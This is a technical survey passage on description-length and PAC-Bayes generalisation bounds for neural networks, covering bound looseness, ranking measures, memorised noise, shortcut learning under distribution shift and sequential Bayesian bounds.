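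| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favoured the compiled solution, which was over 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found from a random start. The objective therefore ranked the solutions correctly, but the optimiser failed to find the better one. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. There, the prior had collapsed to a single broad peak, while their hand-built solution used several narrow ones. They also note that methods inspired by MDL have not yet produced a regulariser that reliably improves generalisation.

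If gradient descent misses an 870-bit solution even when the objective rewards short descriptions, there is little reason to think ordinary training finds the shortest one. But an Occam bound doesn't require the shortest description, only one that is short enough for the amount of data. A preference for large volumes or small weights could be enough for training to find one, but nobody has proved that either is enough for the networks people use in practice.

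## How loose the bounds are, and what they leave unexplained

People use generalisation bounds to certify how often a network will be wrong, to predict which of several networks will do best, and to explain why networks generalise. A bound can do well at one task and badly at another, so its looseness matters more for some purposes than for others.

### Certifying an error rate

A held-out test set usually certifies a network's error more tightly than an Occam bound does. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. If ResNet-18 misclassifies 5.84% of 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the binary-KL form of the test-set bound limits its true error to 6.4%. Lotfi and colleagues, using a code that doesn't depend on the data, computed a bound of 58.2% for a less accurate CIFAR-10 network. For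 the square-root Occam bound to give a margin of 1.2 points with 50,000 training images, the network's description could be at most 17 bits long, which is enough to pick one of about 130,000 networks from a list written in advance.

Description-length bounds have an advantage over held-out bounds when labelled examples are scarce. On the small Egida dataset, the description-length bounds that Lamb and colleagues computed for safety judges were up to 27 points tighter than held-out bounds when only a tiny share of the examples was set aside, though not when a tenth was. On the much larger BeaverTails dataset, the two kinds of bound were always within three points of each other.

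A held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the number of held-out examples. Two updates to a judge with equal held-out error get the same guarantee, even if one's description is a thousand times longer than the other's. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, therefore call validation a measurement after the fact.

### Where the slack comes from

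The 58.2% bound is about 52 points above the measured error of ResNet-18. Roughly half of the gap comes from poor fit, since the compressed network got about a third of its training images wrong. The other half is the penalty for its 1.2 KB description. Both halves depend on the code used to describe the network. A network with no training errors would have a bound of 5.84% if its description took about 4,300 bits, or half a kilobyte. Nobody knows whether ResNet-18 has such a description. Lotfi and colleagues think their method is probably far from the theoretical limit, and suggest nonlinear compression might do better.

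In this case, where a third of the training images are misclassified, the square-root form of the bound is only a fraction of a percentage point looser than the binary-KL form.

The union bound adds slack when many hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, but how much it adds for large networks is unknown. Merging equivalent weight settings saved very little in the language models tested so far, while the random-weight experiments found enormous redundancy in a tiny network. No better proof could tighten the bound in every case, because the union bound is already nearly exact in Langford's example.

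For language models, the worst possible loss is another large source of slack. In Finzi and colleagues' typical case for compute-optimal models, the random-guess and smoothing terms contribute 1.58 of the 1.71 nats. These terms allow for a model that gives almost no probability to the correct next token, which a good model rarely does.

### Ranking networks

A measure that ranks networks correctly is enough for choosing between them, even if its values are far too high. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main comparison used 2,187 combinations of seven settings, such as depth, width and batch size, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks generalised better.

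Each measure's score is its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. A score of 1 means the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, and −1 means it ranks every pair in reverse.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the worst small change in the weights, relative to their size | 0.48 |
| Path norm, from products of weights along each path | 0.37 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise | 0.29 |
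| Number of weights | −0.18 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 |

The best measure in the table orders about 74% of pairs correctly. This is encouraging for description length, because weights that tolerate larger changes need fewer bits. The result for distance from the starting weights is less encouraging, because networks that had moved further tended to have smaller gaps, even though a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights gives them longer descriptions.

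Even a good correlation can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, with random guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. By this method, the depth measure scored 0.11, while sensitivity to the worst small change scored 0.52.

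Averages can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked for the worst case of each of 24 measures derived from those in the earlier study. For every measure, it reports at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

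The bounds that Lotfi and colleagues derived from compressed size favoured a network with only slightly more weights than training images, although wider networks tend to do better on new data. Among language models, the requential codes of Qiu and colleagues favoured larger ones instead, so the earlier preference for small networks was at least partly due to the codes used before.

A tighter bound still doesn't always mean a better network. Lamb and colleagues trained nine versions of a compact update for one judge on each of four datasets. Choosing the version with the tightest bound gave an average test error of 21.7%, while choosing by error on a held-out tenth of the data gave 20.9%. The difference was larger on Egida, where the two methods gave 20.4% and 16.8%. With so few examples, the update with the tightest bound was too small to learn the task as well as a longer one could.

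### A simple rule inside complicated weights

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raise a deeper objection. Most bounds for neural networks rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every hypothesis in a collection at once. They trained a five-layer network on increasing numbers of MNIST images, $n$, using one image per training step. Its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but two bounds based on weight sizes grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights grew with $n$. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

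Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which uniform convergence must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which always point towards the correct label, and $D$ coordinates of random noise, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Its weights on the noise coordinates end up as the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label, +1 or −1.

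The signal adds 4 to the correct label's score on any input. The noise weights are almost uncorrelated with a new input's noise. If $D = 1{,}000n$, they typically shift the score by about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right on new inputs. A training example's own noise, however, adds about 32 to the correct label's score.

Suppose the noise in every training example is now reversed, while the signal and the label stay the same. The score for the correct label becomes $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier misclassifies every example. Noise is equally likely to point either way, so the reversed dataset was as probable as the real one. A uniform guarantee has to cover datasets like it, and therefore can't limit the gap to much less than 100%. This is true even if the collection contains only classifiers that training would return, all of which have tiny true errors.

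Their theorem concerns guarantees that limit the gap in both directions, whereas the Occam bound only limits how far the true error exceeds the training error. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the Occam bound fails here too. A hypothesis fixed in advance with a true error of 1% gets all $n$ examples wrong with probability $0.01^n$. If we divide up $\delta$ as in the proof of the Occam bound, a hypothesis that gets them all wrong almost certainly has a description of at least about $n\log_2 100$, or $6.6n$, bits. A trained classifier with a true error of 1% gets every example in the reversed dataset wrong, so its description has at least 6.6 bits per training example under any code fixed in advance. The binary-KL bound on its error is then at least $1 - 2^{-6.6}$, or 99%.

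No better code can fix this, but a compressed copy of the classifier can avoid it. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a copy that takes only a few numbers to describe and has a small error, so its bound is useful. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that uniform convergence can't extend this guarantee to the original classifier. The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues can, but it would show that the noise weights are harmless without explaining why.

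Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in a network trained in the usual way. The network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. It had 100,000 hidden units and was trained on up to about 65,000 points, and its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although they had the same distribution as ordinary data.

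Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) conjecture that ordinary deep networks also learn a rule that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training examples. If they are right, a short description can account for the rule but not for the exact weights. Their evidence comes from artificial data, though, and they leave open whether uniform convergence might still explain generalisation in networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

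### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues prove that some looseness is unavoidable. For example, suppose a network can label a set of images in every possible way, and the training set covers half of them. One learner ignores the data and always returns the same hypothesis, which happens to be correct. Another fits the training half and guesses the rest, so its error is about 25%. Both return a hypothesis with no training errors. Without further assumptions, an error estimate based only on the training set and the returned hypothesis can't distinguish the two cases, so it must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Their theorem covers any class of hypotheses whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, and it shows that such failures affect a large share of the possible combinations of learner and data source.

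The Occam bound favours some hypotheses in advance by giving them short codewords, and it can be tight when one of them fits the data. If a learner always returns the same hypothesis and that hypothesis has a very long codeword, the expected gap between training and test error is zero but the bound is vacuous. A better proof can't remove this kind of looseness while keeping the bound valid for every learner and data source.

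Knowing the learning algorithm does not always make it possible to estimate the error accurately. Gastpar and colleagues consider parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a learner prefers certain parity functions and sees fewer examples than there are input bits. If one of the preferred functions fits the examples, it may be the true function, with zero error, or the true function may be a different parity function that agrees with it on the training set, in which case the error is 50%. In a version with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the error is off by about 45 percentage points in more than 40% of cases.

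"Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found" recommends stating the data sources or algorithms for which a bound is tight. For description length, the natural condition is that some short hypothesis fits the data, which we can check by compressing a trained network. The paper also acknowledges the view that a bound needn't be tight everywhere, since anyone can compute it for a particular network and see how tight it is.

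### Does the bound change when it should?

Lotfi and colleagues base their explanation partly on the tightness of their bounds. They also argue that the bounds respond correctly when the data or the architecture changes, as in their tests with scrambled pixels, shuffled labels and rotated digits. The bounds also reproduced double descent, in which test error rises as a network gets wider and then falls again. With the random subspace fixed at 35,000 dimensions, the bound got worse with width and then improved, although Lotfi and colleagues expect it to get worse again for still wider networks.

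This is better evidence than a single loose number, because a measure unrelated to generalisation would be unlikely to pass all of these tests. But Jiang and colleagues caution that a change to a network's settings can affect both the measure and the gap without one causing the other. They also warn that shuffling labels is an artificial change, so a measure that detects it may still fail to separate networks trained normally on the same real data. The width experiment compared such normally trained networks, and the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues predicted the wrong trend.

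Description length is therefore most convincing as an explanation of why networks generalise better on some datasets than on others, and better when their architecture suits the data. It is less convincing for the smaller differences between good networks, which are usually what engineers care about.

### Memorising noise without a short description

An Occam bound shows that a short description is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but not that it is necessary. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that it is, and networks that memorise noisy labels show why they are right not to.

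Suppose a short rule gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input, but 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. No predictor can get its error on new labels below 10%. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro study the shortest program that fits every training label, including the flipped ones. They prove that for noise rate $q$, the program's error approaches $2q(1-q)$ as the data grow, or 18% in this example. For noise that can depend on the input, they prove an upper limit of 27.8% on the error, the same as the worst case for ordinary MDL.

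The short program combines the rule with a pseudo-random function that flips 10% of all answers, rather than storing the flipped examples. It includes a seed for which the flips fall on exactly the right training examples. A given seed works with probability of about $2^{-nH(0.1)}$, so specifying one that works takes about $nH(0.1)$ bits. On new inputs, the function still flips 10% of the answers, but these flips are independent of the real noise. The program is wrong whenever exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$.

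Manoj and Srebro note that a longer program could generalise as well as the rule itself by storing the flipped examples in full, since new inputs would almost never match them. We can extend their argument to programs in between. If the function flips a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers, the seed takes about

$$n\Big(0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)$$

bits. Here are the results for 50,000 examples, leaving out the few bits for the rule:

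| Share of new answers flipped | Bits to memorise the noise | Binary-KL bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23,400 | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 1% | 33,900 | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| 0.01% | 66,400 | 60.2% | 10.0% |

All three programs fit the training set perfectly. As the description gets longer, the bound rises while the actual error falls. The last program predicts almost as well as possible, but its bound is above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

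A better code can't bring the bound below the value in the first row. Even for someone who knows the rule, the flipped labels contain about 23,400 bits of noise, so any network that fits them all almost certainly takes at least that many bits to describe. Its bound is therefore at least 27.8%, however well it predicts new examples.

Wilson argues that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds describe benign overfitting, in which a model that can fit noise still generalises well. The argument holds for a network that could have fitted noise but learned from clean labels, because the bounds don't penalise unused flexibility. It doesn't cover a network that has memorised many wrong labels and still predicts almost perfectly.

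We can explain that network better by separating the rule from the exceptions. If the rule takes 800 bits and gets 10% of the training labels wrong, the binary-KL form limits its error to about 15%. If the memorising network disagrees with the rule on only 0.01% of new inputs, unlabelled data could be used to estimate that disagreement and extend nearly the same guarantee to the network. A short description then accounts for most of the network's success, but it doesn't explain why training would confine the damage from memorised labels to such a small part of the input space.

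### When the noise model is wrong

A preference for short messages can lead to a worse predictor even when the learner doesn't have to fit every label. The Occam section described how ordinary MDL can choose a lucky rule over a better one. Grünwald and Langford showed in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that Bayesian learning can also fail when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the data source correctly.

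A Bayesian learner weights each hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its total message length, so it makes the same comparisons as MDL, but it predicts by a weighted vote over all hypotheses. The following example shows why that vote may not cancel out the luck of individual hypotheses.

Suppose 46% of examples are hard. One good rule gets every easy example right and has an overall error of 10%. An endless list of other rules also gets every easy example right, but these rules are no better than coin tosses on hard ones. As in the MDL example, some of them match all $n$ training labels by luck. With a suitable code, stating the position of the first such rule takes about $0.46n$ bits, while correcting the good rule's errors takes about $0.469n$ bits. With enough data, the lucky rules therefore get almost all of the weight. Their votes on a new hard example are still coin tosses, so the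 learner is wrong on half of the hard examples. Its overall error is 23%, compared with 10% for the good rule.

The mistake is in the noise model, in which the good rule is equally likely to be wrong on every example. If a hypothesis could assign lower confidence to hard examples, correcting the good rule's errors would take only about $0.35n$ bits, and both MDL and Bayes would favour it.

Neural networks give a probability for each input, so they can express this kind of uncertainty when the input shows that an example is hard. That makes the failure less likely for them than for yes-or-no rules. But a network trained until it fits every noisy label with near certainty no longer expresses this uncertainty on its training examples, and its message must include the bits it used to memorise the noise.

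## Short descriptions outside the training distribution

The Occam bound limits the error on new data from the same source as the training data. If another source has the same correct labels, and no input is more than $k$ times as likely under it as under the original source, the error is at most $k$ times as large. A limit of 1% becomes 5% when $k$ is 5, but when $k$ is 100 it becomes 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound doesn't cover inputs that the original source never produces.

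Yang and colleagues give a small example in their work on recursive language models. The task is to recognise strings in which a block of 0s is followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. One rule compares the lengths of the two blocks, and another accepts only 01 and 0011. The rules agree on all 31 training strings, so whichever is shorter gets the better guarantee. But the second rule wrongly rejects every qualifying string longer than those in the training set. Only one string of six symbols qualifies, 000111, so the rule is wrong on just 1 in 64 random strings of that length.

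### A more general language costs little in distribution

Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. Chain-of-thought models write all the intermediate steps in one long sequence and can read all of it. Recursive models open a separate context for each subproblem, such as double(2), and pass only the answer back.

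Both kinds learn from the same calculations, and the correct next token depends only on the current context. The chain-of-thought model therefore has access to a lot of irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues proved that a slightly deeper transformer can locate the current context in the full sequence and then apply any rule available to the recursive model. A rule that takes $L$ bits in the recursive model's language takes at most

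$$C L + C_0$$

bits in the chain-of-thought language, where the constants don't depend on the task or the data. The zero-error Occam bound then grows by a factor of roughly $C$. The construction uses three copies of each attention head and two of each feed-forward block, so $C$ is probably around three at most. The chain-of-thought language can also express vast numbers of useless rules, but they don't affect the bound unless training returns one of them.

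The experiments fit this result. When the test expressions came from the same source as the training expressions, the recursive model became accurate with fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up and both ended up nearly perfect.

### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the true rule on every training input but has a shorter description. It must be wrong on some other input, since otherwise it would be the same rule. If a shortcut exists, a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits the training data will never pick the true rule.

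Suppose the shortest rule that fits the full sequences is shorter than any rule that fits the isolated contexts. Their theorem shows that this rule must get some training subproblem wrong when it appears alone, despite solving it correctly within the full sequence. Otherwise the rule would also fit the isolated contexts, contradicting the assumption that every rule fitting them is longer.

To test what happens outside the training distribution, Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

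| Length relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 2.5–3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model soon does no better than guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy falls mainly in the last row, where some of its separate contexts are also longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, its accuracy in that row is 85.0%.

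These results alone don't show that the chain-of-thought model learned a shortcut. Both models use a separate set of learned numbers for each position in the sequence. The chain-of-thought model had little or no training at positions far beyond the limit, so it might have failed there even if it had learned the right rule.

A second experiment avoids this problem by building a known shortcut into the training data. The expressions have the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a longer calculation whose value is $z$. In training, Y is always $z - z^4$ modulo 10, which makes the final answer equal to $z$. For example, if $z = 3$, squaring twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model can get every training example right by copying $z$ from earlier in the sequence. In the test, Y no longer depends on $z$. If $z = 3$ and Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but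 copying still gives 3.

The chain-of-thought model got 100% on new examples like those in training and 7.0% on the altered ones, where it gave the copied value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model got 87.3% of the altered examples right. It can't copy $z$, because the context for the final addition contains only the result of the second squaring, and 3 and 7 both lead to 1. It may make errors because the final additions in training include only ten of the forty possible pairs of numbers.

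Across six planted shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model followed the shortcut in 70% to 99% of the altered examples. One of these shortcuts was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the sequence. The recursive model answered 86% to 99.7% of the altered examples correctly.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn a shortcut instead of a rule that it could also have learned. It doesn't show how common such shortcuts are in ordinary data, since Yang and colleagues designed these shortcuts to be invisible to the recursive model. In variants where the separate context also revealed $z$, the recursive model could learn the same shortcut. They also didn't measure the description lengths of the trained networks, so the claim that the models learned the shortcut because it was shorter is an inference.

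### More data can help or hurt

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimated description lengths in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue. Every image also had a watermark, which could help predict the label but took many bits to learn.

Two-part MDL predicts that the preferred clue will change as data accumulate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

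| Clue | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Shortest total message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.50 | Up to 2,500 examples |
| Shape | 1,050 | 0.10 | 2,500 to 80,000 |
| Watermark | 5,050 | 0.05 | Over 80,000 |

If the colours and watermarks change after training, only the network that uses shape will keep working. Collecting more data helps up to a point, beyond which it makes the watermarks worth learning.

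When Marty and colleagues varied the reliability and complexity of the clues, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched clues more gradually than the theory predicts. The length estimates come from subtracting the final loss from a prequential code length, so they aren't lengths of actual codes, but they predicted the order of events well.

More data rules out colour in this example because predicting from colour produces errors on the training data. Copying $z$ produces none, so it remains the shorter description no matter how many examples of the same kind are added.

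### When the shortest rule is the right one

Sometimes a preference for simplicity leads to the right rule. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to reproduce its input, using points near four corners of a cube, and it also worked near the other four. Networks they deliberately trained to behave differently near those other corners had larger weights. Their theorems guarantee success on a new distribution if the true model is the simplest of all those that fit the training distribution. This assumption fails when a shortcut fits the training distribution and is simpler than the true model.

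Enough of the right data will rule out every shortcut. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that receives every string up to some length, correctly labelled, and returns the simplest rule that fits. If the true rule is a finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is which of $c$ states it is in, the learner can find it from strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols. This is because any two automata with at most $c$ states that implement different rules disagree on some string of that length or shorter.

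For five states, this means 511 strings of 0s and 1s, and for twenty states about 550 billion. No finite automaton can recognise equal blocks of 0s and 1s. That takes a more powerful kind of rule, a context-free grammar. The simplest grammar that fits also becomes correct eventually, but Chen and colleagues proved that the required length of the training strings cannot be computed from the grammar's length.

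### A guarantee without independent sampling

Another kind of guarantee requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. It applies to a learner that predicts one label at a time and sees the correct answer after each prediction.

Suppose the correct yes-or-no labels follow a rule with an $L$-bit codeword. A learner gives every rule a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length and predicts by weighted majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, the learner deletes the rules that voted for the wrong answer. This removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ is left. The true rule never makes a mistake, so its weight of $2^{-L}$ remains, and $m$ can't exceed $L$. If the true rule takes 8,000 bits, the learner makes at most 8,000 mistakes, even if the inputs never end and an adversary chooses them.

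Solomonoff's method of prediction has a similar guarantee. Its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol. If a $K$-bit program prints the sequence, these errors add up to at most $K\ln 2$ over the whole infinite sequence (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). Solomonoff extended the result in 1978 to sequences drawn from any computable probability distribution.

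The vote is important because a learner that follows only the shortest surviving rule might eliminate just one rule with each mistake, and about a million rules can come before one with a 20-bit codeword. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, proved bounds for both methods when the hypotheses give probabilities. The bound for a single MDL choice is exponentially larger than the one for a Bayesian vote, and in the worst case it can't be improved.

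For a Bayesian learner with prior $P$, Banerjee (2006), in *On Bayesian Bounds*, gives a general form. On any sequence of data, and for any distribution $Q$ over hypotheses,

$$\text{total loss of the Bayesian learner} \;\le\; \text{average total loss under } Q + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Banerjee derives this from the same inequality that the PAC-Bayes proof uses to move from $P$ to $Q$. The PAC-Bayes proof must also bound an average over the prior, and that step requires independent examples. In the sequential proof, the corresponding average is the probability that the Bayesian learner assigns to the whole list of labels. The logarithm of this probability is minus the learner's total loss, so the proof needs no assumption about the source.

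### Bushnaq's bound for network weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, applies this kind of argument to neural networks, as part of an attempt to treat weight space like a programming language. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a finite box of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each yes-or-no label. Let $w^*$ be any setting of the weights, which serves as a reference predictor. Then for every number of examples $N$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

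$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell_t(\text{Bayes}) \;\le\; C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell_t(w^*),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the expected loss in bits on label $t$. The description length $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of a share of the box. That share contains all the weights whose log-probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ bits of those of $w^*$, for both labels and for every input that may occur.

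The proof starts from the Bayesian learner's probability for the whole list of labels, which is the average, over the box, of the probability that each setting of the weights gives the list. Counting the contributions from outside the matching region as zero can only lower this average. Inside the region, each label gets at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives it. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

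Suppose the region takes up $2^{-8000}$ of the box at a tolerance of 0.001 bits. Over 100,000 labels, the Bayesian learner then loses at most 8,100 bits more than the reference predictor, or 0.081 bits per label. This holds even if the inputs change completely halfway through. But the bound on the learner's loss includes the reference predictor's loss, so it is useful only if some setting of the weights predicts well both before and after the change.

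The learning coefficient depends on the average loss over the training distribution, while $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ requires agreement on every possible input. Requiring agreement on every input can make the region much smaller and the description much longer. Bushnaq notes that ruling out some inputs, such as images above a certain brightness, might shorten the description. Banerjee's version requires agreement only on a particular list of inputs, but requiring it everywhere gives a single number that works for any list.

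The bound also requires Bayesian updating, but people train networks by gradient descent. Even if the two behave similarly, nobody knows how large $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ is for networks used in practice, and Bushnaq lists estimating it as an open problem.

### When the learning stops

The sequential bound is consistent with the shortcut results because it limits the total loss of a learner that keeps learning. Suppose only two rules fit all the training data, a shortcut of 10 bits and the true rule of 30 bits. Because both fit equally well, a Bayesian learner still favours the shortcut by about a million to one after training. On the first new input where the rules disagree, it gives the correct label a probability of about one in a million, a loss of 20 bits. The correct label then eliminates the shortcut, and the total loss stays within the bound of 30 bits.

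A learner frozen after training loses 20 bits on every such input, or 20,000 bits over a thousand of them. Bounds on the learner that kept updating do not apply to the frozen copy.

Freezing is much safer when all the examples are independent draws from one source. If the weighted vote makes at most $L$ mistakes on $N$ examples, a copy frozen just before a randomly chosen example has an expected error of at most $L/N$ on that example, and the same expected error on any later example, because they all come from the same source. For 8,000 bits and 60,000 examples, this bound is 13.3%, not far from the zero-error Occam limit of 9.2%. After a shift, the later examples come from a different source, so the frozen copy's error on the old examples no longer limits its error on the new ones.
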